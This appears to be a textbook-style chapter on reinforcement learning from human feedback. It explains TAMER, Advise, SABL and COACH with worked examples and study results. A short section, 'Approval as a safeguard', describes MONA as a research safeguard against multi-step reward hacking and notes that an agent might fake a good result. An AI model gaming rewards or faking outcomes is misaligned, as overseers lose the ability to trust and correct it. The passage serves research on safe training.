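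A network that takes images as input has far too many parameters for a trainer to set in a few minutes. Warnell and colleagues therefore trained most of it in advance. They let an agent play at random and used the screens to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to reconstruct it. The autoencoder reduced two screens, or 51,200 pixel values, to 100 numbers. The trainer's feedback only had to train a small network that predicts a score for each action from these 100 numbers.

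Deep TAMER also reuses the trainer's comments. Trainers commented about once every 25 time steps, and the agent stored each comment with the actions it might refer to. Every 10 steps, it drew some of the old comments and learned from them again. TAMER compares the trainer's score with a weighted sum of its predictions, while Deep TAMER moves each prediction towards the score separately, giving more weight to the actions the comment more likely refers to.

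After 10 minutes of practice, nine people each trained a Bowling agent for 15 minutes. The agents' average score passed the trainers' average after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's by the end. Six of the nine trainers produced an agent that played better than they did. Nine people also trained the original TAMER on the same game screens, but it learned nothing useful, probably because its weighted sum was too simple for raw pixels. Two standard deep reinforcement learning methods also learned nothing useful in the same 15 minutes, and comparable methods had scored only 35 to 70 points out of 270 after days of training.

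An agent can beat its trainer because judging a throw in Bowling is easier than making one. Warnell and colleagues tested only this game, and it suits training from human feedback particularly well because it gives a reward only after a long series of moves, while a trainer can see what made a throw good.

Their trainers also tended to wait until the pins had fallen, 2 to 4 seconds after the decisive move, before giving feedback. Agents that spread credit evenly over a window reaching back 4 seconds learned better than agents using the gamma distribution, which gives most credit to the last second or so. Designers should therefore find out which events trainers wait for, as well as how quickly they react.

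### Combining approval with a task reward

TAMER ignores any reward that the task provides, which wastes useful information if that reward is reliable. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, describe human feedback as rich in information but flawed, and task reward as poor in information but flawless. The trainer comments on individual actions but makes mistakes, while the task reward is correct by definition but may be uninformative until the end of the task.

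They had a person train a TAMER agent first, then used its finished model Ĥ to help a Sarsa agent learn from the task reward. Of the eight combinations they tried, four did well enough for further tests. In each, β sets how much influence the trainer's model has:

| Method | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Learns from the reward R + βĤ |
| Q augmentation | Uses Q + βĤ both to choose actions and to update Q |
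| Action biasing | Chooses the action with the highest Q + βĤ, but updates Q from the task reward alone |
| Control sharing | Takes the trainer's favourite action with probability β, and otherwise chooses for itself |

For all but Q augmentation, β shrinks as the agent gains experience, so that the task reward has the final word.

The corridor shows why it matters where Ĥ enters. The true reward is −1 per step, and the trainer's model gives +1 for right and −0.5 for left. With reward shaping, one round trip between C and B earns −2 + 0.5β. At β = 10 the trip gains 3, so the undiscounted agent never enters the house. With action biasing, the same β only adds 10 to "right" and subtracts 5 from "left" when the agent chooses. The agent goes straight in, and its Q values still reflect the true reward of −1 per step. A mistaken trainer also does less lasting damage under action biasing, because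 once β has shrunk, the agent chooses by values it learned from the true reward. With reward shaping, it first has to unlearn values distorted by the trainer's scores.

Knox and Stone's experiments in the mountain car task support this. They used one model from an average trainer and one from the best of the 19 trainers. Action biasing earned the most reward over 500 attempts with both models, followed by control sharing. These were the only two combinations that earned more in total than the best trainer's model did alone. Reward shaping also outperformed Sarsa, but by a smaller margin.

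Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, repeated the comparison and added a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. Action biasing and control sharing again did best, and they worked over a wider range of β. Reward shaping made no significant difference on the pole task, even at its best setting. Q augmentation, which affects both action choices and updates, did better than reward shaping but worse than the other two methods.

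Designers often set initial Q values too high so that an agent tries every action. This works against a trainer's advice. Each recommended action loses its inflated value as soon as the agent tries it, while the actions the trainer dislikes keep theirs and begin to look better. Knox and Stone got better results when they started with low values.

In the same work, they let a trainer step in while the agent was already learning from the task reward. Nobody knows in advance when the trainer will comment, so instead of following a fixed schedule for β, the agent raised it in situations similar to those the trainer had recently commented on and let it decay during periods without training. Both action biasing and control sharing outperformed Sarsa on both tasks, but each condition had only three training runs, with one of the researchers as the trainer.

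Some recent work uses human signals in several of these places at once. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) measures blood flow in the observer's brain instead of recording key presses. It uses these measurements to adjust the reward and the Q values, and to decide which recorded sequences of behaviour the agent learns from first.

### When the trainer's standards change

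TAMER writes the trainer's score as H(s, a), a function of only the state and the action, which assumes that the score doesn't depend on how well the agent has been behaving. Knox and Stone doubted this assumption from the start. Both early TAMER papers call the trainer's scoring function a moving target, because trainers probably expect more as the agent improves. Knox, Fasel and Stone give the analogy of an owner teaching a dog to touch a circle on a wall, who at first rewards the dog for approaching the wall and later only for touching the circle.

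They responded by using learning methods that give recent comments more weight. This handles some changes well. If the trainer in the corridor gradually stops praising steps to the right, TAMER ignores the steps that get no comment, and the agent keeps going right. If the praise merely weakens, "right" still ranks above "left".

The model can rank actions wrongly when the trainer comments on them at different times. Suppose a robot can shuffle or take a full step. Early on, the trainer gives +1 for a shuffle because it is in the right direction. Later, the trainer expects more and gives +0.5 for a full step. The model now ranks the shuffle higher, although the trainer prefers the step, and the ranking stays wrong until the robot shuffles again and the trainer gives the shuffle a lower score. In MacGlashan and colleagues' experiments, a robot trained with TAMER mastered a behaviour, then unlearned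 it when the trainer's feedback changed.

*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) deals with shifting standards by comparing scores only with others from the same short period. It builds on GUIDE, a system that uses a trainer's live scores as a continuous reward and learns to predict them, so that training can continue after the person leaves. Pref-GUIDE converts the scores into preferences for one moment over another and learns from those. In the robot example, it would never compare the early +1 with the late +0.5. It could learn whether shuffling or stepping is better only if the robot did both within the same period.

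A designer can check for changes in the trainer's standards by recording the predicted and actual scores for each comment. If errors in familiar situations shrink and then grow again, mostly in the same direction, the trainer has probably changed standards. Errors that are large only when the agent moves fast suggest that the assumed distribution of feedback delays is wrong. If the predictions are accurate but the agent still fails at the task, the trainer is probably not looking far enough ahead.

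### Approval as a safeguard

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on methods for tuning language models, describes TAMER as one of the first approaches similar to modern ones, because it learned a model of human scores and used that model to learn a policy.

A more closely related method is *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent maximises its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, and ignores later rewards. Knox and Stone chose a discount factor of 0 because the trainer had already considered the future, whereas MONA limits the agent's foresight to discourage multi-step reward hacking, in which a far-sighted agent might find a plan of several steps that earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't want. An agent that optimises one step at a time has little incentive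 to prepare such a plan unless the overseer approves of each preparation. It can still exploit a flaw that earns a high reward in a single step, which *MONA* treats as an easier problem to fix.

This protection depends on where the approval comes from. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) studies learned approval and addresses a weakness the original work left open. The more the overseer bases approval on results the agent has already achieved, the closer the method comes to ordinary reinforcement learning, and the weaker its guarantees become. The Bowling trainers who waited for the pins to fall gave this kind of approval. It helped their agents learn, but in a task where the agent could fake a good result, the overseer would need to judge the action before seeing the outcome.

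## Treating feedback as evidence about the wanted policy

TAMER learns from the size of the trainer's comments. Advise uses only whether a comment means "right" or "wrong" and infers the wanted policy from these labels with Bayes' rule. In Ho and colleagues' garden experiments, the learners that read feedback as a signal worked in much the same way.

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues introduced Advise in *Policy Shaping* (2013). They use "policy shaping" as a name for the whole approach, because feedback changes the agent's policy directly instead of its rewards. (Elsewhere the same term refers to a strategy that trainers use.)

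### From labels to a probability

Advise has one parameter, the *consistency* C, which is the probability that a label is correct. (This C is a number, not the last cell of the corridor.) Before any feedback, each action has a probability of ½ of being wanted. Suppose the trainer labels an action "right" n times and "wrong" m times. If the trainer wants the action, n labels are correct and m are mistakes, which has probability Cⁿ(1 − C)ᵐ. If the trainer doesn't want it, the probability is (1 − C)ⁿCᵐ. Bayes' rule divides the first probability by the sum of the two. Most of the terms cancel, leaving only the difference d = n − m:

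P(wanted) = Cᵈ / (Cᵈ + (1 − C)ᵈ)

With C = 0.8, this probability is 0.80 after one "right", 0.94 after two and 0.98 after three. With C = 0.55, it is only 0.65 after three, and the agent needs 14 more "right" labels than "wrong" ones to reach 0.94, which takes about 140 labels on average. With C = 0.8, reaching 0.94 takes between three and four labels on average.

If only one action in each state can be right, a label on one action is also evidence about the others. Advise then gives each action a weight of [C / (1 − C)]ᵈ and divides it by the total to get a probability. At C = 0.8, each "right" multiplies an action's weight by 4 and each "wrong" divides it by 4. Suppose the trainer in the corridor has once approved of entering the house and once disapproved of turning back. The weights are 4 and ¼, so entering has a probability of 0.94. For a robot with five moves, a single "wrong" lowers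 the probability of that move from 0.20 to 0.06 and raises each of the others to only 0.24.

Advise assumes that the agent is also learning from a task reward. Griffith and colleagues used Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a range of plausible values for each action instead of a single estimate, and uses these ranges to calculate the probability that each action is the best. Advise multiplies this probability by the one from the labels and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, after some bad luck, the agent might calculate a probability of only 0.3 that entering the house is best. Multiplying by the 0.94 from the trainer's labels gives 0.28 for entering and 0.04 for turning back, or 0.87 and 0.13 after rescaling. As the agent gains experience, its own probabilities move closer to 0 or 1 and outweigh a few labels, so the designer doesn't need to set a schedule for reducing the trainer's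 influence, which action biasing and control sharing require.

### Tests with simulated and human trainers

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of the arcade games Pac-Man and Frogger. Pac-Man had to eat two pellets and avoid a ghost on a five-by-five grid. Frogger had to cross a road with two cars and two water hazards on a four-by-four grid. A program acted as the trainer and labelled a fixed share of the agent's actions with a fixed accuracy. Each score below is the reward gained over 300 games compared with Bayesian Q-learning alone, as a fraction of the maximum possible. A score of 0 means that feedback made no difference.

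| Labels | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On every action, all correct | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| On every action, all correct | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| On half of actions, 80% correct | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| On half of actions, 80% correct | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Advise did best with perfect labels, but action biasing beat it in Pac-Man when the labels were less frequent and less accurate. Griffith and colleagues think action biasing gave the feedback too much weight, which in this case pushed Pac-Man towards the goal without trapping it in a loop.

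For the other two conditions, the headings in the paper's results table contradict the settings printed beneath them, but the discussion follows the headings. If the headings are right, control sharing fell to −2.87 in Pac-Man when the trainer labelled every action but was right only 55 per cent of the time, while Advise stayed at −0.01. When the labels were always correct but covered only a tenth of the actions, Advise scored 0.21 and action biasing 0.16.

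The comparison favoured Advise in two ways. Advise received the true value of C, while the other methods kept settings tuned for perfect feedback. Where a state had several equally good actions, the researchers subtracted 10 points from all but one, because Advise assumes a single best action. Still, Advise has the practical advantage of needing only one setting. In a larger version of Frogger with 33,360 states and unchanged settings, Advise still sped up learning, while the other methods made almost no difference.

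*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg et al., 2015) replaced the simulated teacher with 26 people. Each person labelled the same recorded Pac-Man games, and the researchers trained agents on the labels with C set to 0.7. Over 1,000 games on two boards, agents without a teacher averaged 426 and 354 points. The averages rose to 444 and 372 with a simulated teacher, and to 462 and 413 with human teachers. The simulated teacher marked every move as wrong unless it fit one particular way of winning, while people approved of several good strategies. The researchers used the version of the formula that judges each action separately, so the agent could treat more than one action as right.

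### What silence means

The human teachers in this experiment gave no feedback on 30 per cent of the actions. Advise learns nothing from silence, although when a trainer praises every good move and ignores the bad ones, silence indicates that a move was bad.

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, built an algorithm called SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning) to use this information. It assumes that the trainer misjudges an action with probability ε. If the trainer judges the action to be right, they stay silent with probability μ⁺ and otherwise praise it. If they judge it to be wrong, they stay silent with probability μ⁻ and otherwise punish it. Averaging over correct and mistaken judgments gives the probability of silence:

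P(silence | wanted) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

P(silence | unwanted) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

Suppose the agent in the corridor turns back from the last cell and the trainer says nothing. Both moves were equally likely to be wanted beforehand, and ε is 0.05. What the agent should conclude depends on the trainer's strategy:

| Strategy | μ⁺ | μ⁻ | Silence if turning back is wanted | Silence if it is unwanted | Probability that it is wanted |
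|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced: comments on nearly everything | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Reward-focused: mostly praises | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Punishment-focused: mostly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

When the trainer does comment, SABL draws the same conclusion as Advise with C = 1 − ε.

The agent usually doesn't know the trainer's strategy in advance. An extended version, I-SABL (the I is for "inferring"), infers it from situations where the right move is already clear. Suppose the agent is sure that it should go right from A, and it has stepped left there twice without feedback. If the three strategies were equally likely before, the reward-focused one now has a probability of 0.96. When the trainer is also silent about turning back from the last cell, the agent gives that move a probability of 0.16, almost the same as if it had known the strategy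 from the start.

In practice, no single situation is completely clear at the start. I-SABL therefore alternates between estimating the trainer's strategy from its best guess of the wanted policy, and improving the guess using the estimated strategy. For each state, it picks the action with the highest value of

α × (praises − punishments) + β × (silences)

Here α is always positive. The sign of β depends on the inferred strategy, and is negative if the trainer mostly praises.

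Loftin and colleagues tested both algorithms with volunteers who trained a virtual dog to chase rats. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the screen, and the dog had to run to the correct edge. Trainers were reward-focused in 125 sessions, balanced in 93, punishment-focused in 6 and mostly silent in 3. Some of the volunteers came from dog-training groups, where teaching by praise alone is common. Among paid online workers, most trainers were balanced.

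In one study, SABL assumed a balanced trainer and learned the whole task in 53 per cent of sessions, while two algorithms that averaged feedback as numbers did so in 17 and 19 per cent. The numerical learners could not have failed by repeating a cycle of moves to collect praise, because the dog's moves didn't affect where the next rat appeared. Some of the difference may arise because they added up repeated clicks, while SABL counted only the last one, which let trainers correct a mistake. A separate study isolates the effect of silence better because it compared SABL with I-SABL. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50 per cent of sessions and SABL in 23 per cent.

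Misreading a trainer's silence can be worse than ignoring it. In a simulated grid with 192 possible target policies, the trainer mostly gave praise. SABL found the target in 65 steps on average when set to assume such a trainer, and I-SABL took 69. A version that ignored silence took 153, and one that assumed the trainer mostly punished failed to find the target in most runs.

Telling teachers how the agent will interpret silence doesn't necessarily help. Cederborg and colleagues told half of their teachers that the agent would take silence as approval, and those teachers gave less useful labels. Agents learned best when they treated silence as "good", even when the teachers had been told that it would count as "bad". However, the recorded games contained better-than-random play, so marking every move as "good" also beat marking every move as "bad". The advantage of treating silence as "good"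 may therefore reflect the games more than what people mean by silence.

### Praise for nearly right actions

Advise and SABL treat every unwanted action as equally wrong. This is a poor fit for a task such as setting the brightness of a lamp, where someone may praise a level close to their favourite. He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, assume that praise becomes less likely with distance from the preferred action:

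P(praise) = μ⁺ exp(−(a − a*)² / 2σ²)

Here a* is the preferred action, μ⁺ is now the highest probability of praise, and σ describes how tolerant the trainer is. With σ = 1, a light level one step from the preferred level is praised 61 per cent as often as the preferred level, and a level two steps away 14 per cent as often. Punishment becomes more likely as the distance from the preferred level grows. The algorithm alternates between estimating the preferred action and adjusting σ to fit the feedback.

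Forty students used the system to set a real lamp with ten brightness levels for reading, watching videos and talking. It found their preferred level in 6.0 steps per activity on average, compared with 8.2 for I-SABL. Students who chose the levels themselves took 7.9 steps, because they had to compare similar settings. In another experiment, 40 people trained a virtual dog, and the new algorithm again did better than I-SABL. In that task, the chance of catching the rat fell with distance along the same kind of curve that the algorithm assumes, which suited it. The algorithm also needs a meaningful distance between actions, so it works for brightness levels but not for choices like "left" and "right".

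### When the agent trusts the trainer too much

Designers rarely know C exactly. Griffith and colleagues tried three estimates when the true value was 0.8. An estimate of 0.55 made the feedback almost useless, while an estimate of 1.0 sped up learning. They recommended the closest possible overestimate, but warned that overestimating can lead to a worse policy when feedback is rare. In a shorter account of the same work, they simply recommended getting as close to the true value as possible.

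The overestimate probably helped because the simulated trainer labelled half of all actions, so correct labels soon cancelled out the mistakes. With only three labels per action and C = 0.8, most of the labels are wrong for about one action in ten. If two of the three are wrong, an agent that assumes 0.8 gives the wrong conclusion odds of 4 to 1, which its own experience can soon outweigh, while an agent that assumes 0.99 gives it odds of 99 to 1. An agent that assumes exactly 1.0 gives an action zero probability after one mistaken "wrong" label, and good experience can't raise it because the agent multiplies that zero by the probability from experience.

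In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) recommend erring on the low side. They studied agents that infer a reward function from demonstrations, comparisons and stop commands. Their "rationality" coefficient plays a role similar to C. Zero means the person chooses at random, and higher values mean fewer mistakes. They proved that when a person makes a poor choice, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed coefficient rises. If the person makes no mistakes, a low setting does little harm, because the true reward function is still among the best explanations.

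They estimated the coefficient by asking people for feedback on tasks with known answers. A designer using Advise could have the trainer label 20 moves of known quality. If 16 labels are correct, the estimate is 0.8 with a standard error of about 0.09, so 0.7 would be a cautious setting.

The agent can also estimate C during training. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) does this by comparing each trainer's labels with the agent's current estimate of which action is best. Suppose the agent assigns a 90 per cent probability to a move being right, and the trainer has called it "right" three times and "wrong" once. The estimate of C from that move is (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1) / 4 = 0.7. The agent repeats this calculation as its beliefs change and averages over many moves.

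In simulated Pac-Man with eight trainers, the estimates of C converged to the true values, which ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. A trainer with C = 0.2 is wrong 80 per cent of the time, so the agent can reverse the labels and learn as much as from a trainer with C = 0.8. The method needs the task reward as an independent check because, from labels alone, the agent cannot distinguish a trainer who is right 80 per cent of the time from one who wants the opposite behaviour and is wrong 80 per cent of the time.

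In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) found that agents that estimated C did well whatever its true value, while agents that assumed it was 0.8 did badly when the true value was lower. But when the true value was 0.8, the agents that assumed it did best. The trainers in this study were also simulated.

### What the labels have to be like

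Using a single C means assuming that the trainer is equally reliable everywhere. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz built their REPaIR framework on the observation that the quality of feedback can depend on the state and the action. For example, in the corridor, a trainer who cannot see the door might label moves accurately at A but guess at the last cell.

The formula also treats repeated labels as independent evidence. Cederborg and colleagues point out that someone who misjudges a move once will probably misjudge it again. At C = 0.8, three "right" labels from such a trainer give the agent a confidence of 0.98, although they may contain no more information than one label.

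Both Advise and SABL assume that the target stays fixed and that labels don't depend on how well the agent has been behaving. These assumptions are especially risky when the agent learns from silence. Suppose a trainer praises the agent three times for entering the house, then stops because the agent has learned the move. If SABL assumes a reward-focused trainer with the values in the table above, five silent runs are enough to make turning back look like the wanted move. One of Loftin and colleagues' participants described deliberately praising correct moves less often as the dog improved. In about 85 per cent of sessions in their first volunteer study, the trainer used the same strategy in both halves, but the sessions were short.

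In its basic form, Advise keeps a separate count for every state and action, so it learns nothing about states the trainer hasn't seen. *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces* (Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz) replaces the counts with a neural network that learns from noisy labels which actions are best. In simulation, it matched or outperformed the comparison methods. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (2026) addresses a harder problem, in which the agent doesn't know in advance what the feedback means and different users express the same opinion in different ways.

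A designer can check the assumed C against moves the trainer has labelled more than once. If mistakes are independent, two labels for the same move should disagree with probability 2C(1 − C), which is 32 per cent at C = 0.8. More disagreement suggests that the assumed C is too high or that the trainer's target has changed. Less disagreement may mean that the trainer is more reliable than assumed or keeps making the same mistake. If the agent avoids a move that has repeatedly earned a high task reward, it is probably giving the trainer's labels too much weight. If it learns a move and then drops it during a period without feedback, it is probably misinterpreting the lack of feedback.

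## Treating feedback as advantage

TAMER and Advise both assume that a trainer's opinion of a move depends only on the move and the situation. Turning back at C should earn the agent the same −0.5 whether it has never reached the house or has reached it twenty times in a row. COACH treats feedback as *policy-dependent*, meaning that it also depends on how the agent has been behaving. According to *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), TAMER assumes that the trainer rates each action against a fixed ideal policy, while COACH assumes that the trainer rates it against the agent's current policy.

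### The same step after bad, middling and good behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption with online participants, who trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow tile as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. They told each participant that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest route that avoided them.

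Each participant then rated every step of three walks on a slider from −50 to +50, with the negative side labelled as scolding and a mild shock and the positive side as praise and treats. The dog followed a script that did not depend on the ratings. It behaved as described on the first two walks, and on the third every dog took the "alright" route. The researchers compared the ratings for the first step of that third walk, which was the same for everyone.

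| Dog's first two walks | Mean rating | Median | Standard deviation | What advantage predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 | Positive |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | About 0 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 | Negative, and the lowest of the three |

A fixed standard cannot explain the change of sign. If participants had judged the step only by whether it was right or wrong, the three groups would have given similar ratings.

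The feedback matches advantage less closely. A dog that always starts with the same step does no better or worse than usual by repeating it, so the advantage is 0, yet participants clearly punished the alright dog for repeating its step. The good dog had got worse, so under advantage it should have received the lowest rating, but its average was higher than the alright dog's. That difference could be chance, because the statistical tests found a difference only between the bad dog and the other two.

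Trainers could also have produced these results by comparing each step with the ideal route and giving extra credit for improvement. Or the alright dog may have annoyed people by repeating a detour they had already punished. In either case, the ratings depend on the dog's past behaviour, which TAMER and Advise don't account for. But the experiment doesn't show that people measure how far a step exceeds the agent's average.

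### How praise should change as the agent learns

MacGlashan and colleagues also argue that policy-dependent feedback is useful. They describe three strategies from animal training and show that feedback equal to the advantage produces all of them.

In *differential feedback*, the strength of a comment matches the size of the improvement. For the random walker in the corridor, the advantage of stepping right is +1 at A, +3 at B and +5 at C, so the trainer gives the strongest praise at C, where the choice matters most.

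*Diminishing returns* means praising a good action less as the agent adopts it. The next table lists the advantages for agents whose probability of stepping right is the same in every cell.

| Probability of stepping right | Right at C | Left at C | Right at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +5 | −5 | +3 |
| 0.75 | +0.93 | −2.78 | +0.78 |
| 0.9 | +0.25 | −2.23 | +0.23 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Praise for entering the house falls from +5 to 0 as the agent masters the task. The value of C is an average over the agent's choices, so when the agent always steps right, the value of C equals the value of stepping right, and the difference between them is zero. Turning back still wastes two steps, so it gets −2. An agent with the best possible policy can only receive feedback of zero or less. The trainer can therefore stop commenting once the agent behaves well, without switching the agent from training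 to normal use.

*Policy shaping*, in the trainers' sense, means praising an imperfect action while it improves on the learner's usual behaviour and punishing it once it no longer does. Suppose standing still is worth 0 to a robot, shuffling forward is worth 2 and taking a full step is worth 3. A shuffle has an advantage of about +2 while the robot nearly always stands still, but about −1 once it nearly always takes full steps. By praising the shuffle early on, the trainer can guide the robot towards the full step before it has ever tried one.

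### From the policy gradient to COACH

COACH is based on *actor-critic* algorithms, which have two parts. The actor is the policy. The critic is a learned estimate of how valuable each state is, and after each step it calculates

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The temporal-difference error δ is the reward plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value of the old state. If the values are accurate, δ equals the advantage on average. COACH uses the trainer's feedback in place of δ, so it needs no critic.

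To see why this works, let θ stand for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy π(s, a), and ρ for the expected return. A standard result, the policy gradient theorem, gives the direction in which changing θ raises the return fastest:

∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(s, a) Q(s, a)

Here d(s) measures how often the agent visits state s, with later visits discounted, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. The agent can't calculate these sums directly, but it samples from them as it acts. Because it samples likely actions more often, it has to divide by their probability to avoid counting them too heavily. With the trainer's feedback f in place of Q, the update after each action is

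Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Feedback equal to the action value Q would therefore work. Subtracting any amount v(s) that doesn't depend on the action leaves the average update unchanged, because it only adds the term −v(s) Σₐ ∇π(s, a), which is zero since the action probabilities always add up to 1. Subtracting V(s) turns Q into the advantage, so feedback equal to the advantage works too.

The same argument applies to a cheerful trainer who adds a constant to every comment, as long as the trainer comments on every action. COACH counts silence as zero, so the constant no longer cancels if the trainer comments on only some actions.

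With feedback of this kind, COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. Bahrpeyma classifies methods by their theoretical guarantees and so places COACH above TAMER and policy shaping, which have mainly experimental support.

### One step in the corridor

A common way to turn preferences into probabilities is the *softmax* formula. At C, the agent has one preference number for each move:

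π(right) = e^θᴿ / (e^θᴿ + e^θᴸ)

Both preferences start at 0, so each move has a probability of 0.50. The agent steps right into the house and receives +1. For the chosen move, the gradient divided by the probability is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, and for the other move it is −0.50. With a learning rate of 0.5, the preference for right rises to 0.25 and the preference for left falls to −0.25. The probability of stepping right is now 1 / (1 + e^−0.5), or 0.62.

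A second +1 raises the probability of stepping right to 0.71, and a third raises it to 0.76. If the agent had turned back at the start and received −0.5, that probability would have risen to 0.56. The policy doesn't change when the trainer gives no feedback, and even weak praise makes an action more likely.

COACH can still fail when a trainer praises any step onto a permissible tile, as many participants in the garden experiments did. If both moves at C earn +1, the updates average to zero, but each one makes the move just taken more likely. The agent can therefore come to favor whichever move it happens to make more often at the start, and it can settle on turning back.

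### Comments that cover several actions

For tasks with fast decisions, MacGlashan and colleagues developed a version called Real-time COACH. It has a delay setting d, which tells the agent to apply each comment to what it was doing d steps earlier. It also keeps an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of recent actions that lets one comment affect several of them. At each step, the agent updates the trace e and then the policy:

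e ← λe + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

θ ← θ + α f e

The state s and action a are those from d steps ago. The decay rate λ is between 0 and 1. Each comment affects only one action when λ is 0, and has more effect on earlier actions as λ increases.

Suppose an untrained agent in the corridor happens to walk straight to the house, and the trainer gives no feedback until it arrives, then gives +1. With λ = 0.5 and the same learning rate as before, the probability of stepping right rises to 0.62 at C, 0.56 at B and 0.53 at A. Without an eligibility trace, it would have risen only at C.

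A long trace is riskier if the trainer's comments aren't true advantages. Suppose the agent turns back at C and receives −0.5, then steps right at B and receives +1. With λ = 0.95, the credit for turning back is −0.5 + 0.95 × 1 = +0.45, so the agent becomes more likely to turn back. True advantages average zero over the agent's choices in every state, so later comments add noise to the credit for an earlier action but don't raise or lower it on average.

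### Five behaviours on a TurtleBot

MacGlashan and colleagues tested Real-time COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, the robot chose to drive forward, drive backward, turn either way or do nothing. The trainer used a game controller to send feedback of +1, +4 or −1. They set the delay to six steps, or about 0.2 seconds.

Ordinary feedback used a trace with λ = 0.95, which loses half its strength in under half a second. The +4 feedback used a trace with λ = 0.9999, which takes almost four minutes to lose half its strength. The trainer could therefore use +4 to reinforce a whole sequence of actions.

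The robot learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes, including the time spent checking it:

- following a pink ball
- approaching the ball when it was far away and backing off when it was near
- hiding, by backing away from a near ball and turning away from a distant one
- going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder
- driving to the cylinder

The trainer taught the last two in parts. To teach the robot to drive to the cylinder, for example, the trainer first taught it to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it there, and finally gave a +4. The robot could then drive to the cylinder without the ball.

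A TAMER agent with the same camera features learned the first three behaviours but not the last two. It had no way to reinforce a long sequence, and it tended to forget old behaviour while learning something new.

The trainer was one of the paper's authors and deliberately used differential feedback and diminishing returns, which suit COACH. The results are qualitative and don't include success rates over repeated trials. They show that a skilled trainer can teach a robot this way, but not that most people could.

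### How praise made TAMER unlearn

MacGlashan and colleagues set up a case in which TAMER reliably unlearned a behaviour. The robot was supposed to stay still when it saw the ball and drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. The trainer used many rapid rewards to teach it to stay near the ball, then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. When the trainer showed it both objects, it correctly stayed. The trainer rewarded it once for this, and it drove forward.

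For example, suppose five quick presses have taught TAMER to predict a score of 5 for staying when the ball is in view, and four presses have taught it to predict 4 for driving forward when the cylinder is in view. With both in view, the robot stays because 5 is higher. The trainer then presses once, for a score of 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the prediction for staying drops from 5 to 3, halfway to the new score, so driving forward now has the higher prediction.

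In TAMER, a reward of 1 is evidence that the earlier prediction of 5 was too high, whereas in COACH any positive number makes the robot more likely to repeat the action. If COACH's preferences were 5 for staying and 4 for the other action, the robot would stay with a probability of 0.73, and the same single press would raise this to 0.78.

### Deep COACH

The TurtleBot used hand-designed image features. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) replaced these with a neural network and trained agents in Minecraft, a 3D game world made of blocks. As in Deep TAMER, a pre-trained autoencoder compressed the screen image, so the trainer's feedback only had to train two small layers that choose the action.

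Deep COACH also adds two features to the original algorithm:

- **Replay.** The agent stores each comment with up to ten of the steps that led to it, and learns from random samples of these records. Because the policy has changed since then, it multiplies each step's contribution by the action's current probability divided by its probability at the time.
- **An entropy bonus.** Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions. The bonus keeps the probabilities close together, so a few comments are enough to change which action is the most likely.

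The replay correction accounts for how often the agent now takes an action, but not for the trainer's changing standards. Suppose a trainer praised a robot for shuffling when it shuffled half the time, but would punish shuffling now that the robot does it only 5 per cent of the time. The replayed praise has a tenth of its original weight but still encourages shuffling.

Two of the researchers acted as trainers. In one task, the agent had to find a gold block in the middle of a room, and in the other it had to keep walking clockwise around the edge. Deep COACH learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes with fewer than 100 comments.

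Deep TAMER also learned to find the block reliably, but it needed many comments before its behaviour changed. When walking around the room, it stopped frequently and sometimes got stuck turning left and right. Arumugam and colleagues attribute this to successive comments whose credit windows overlapped, the same problem that made the fast agent in the corridor shuttle between B and C. Both methods occasionally forgot what they had learned. Deep COACH nearly always recovered, while Deep TAMER sometimes didn't.

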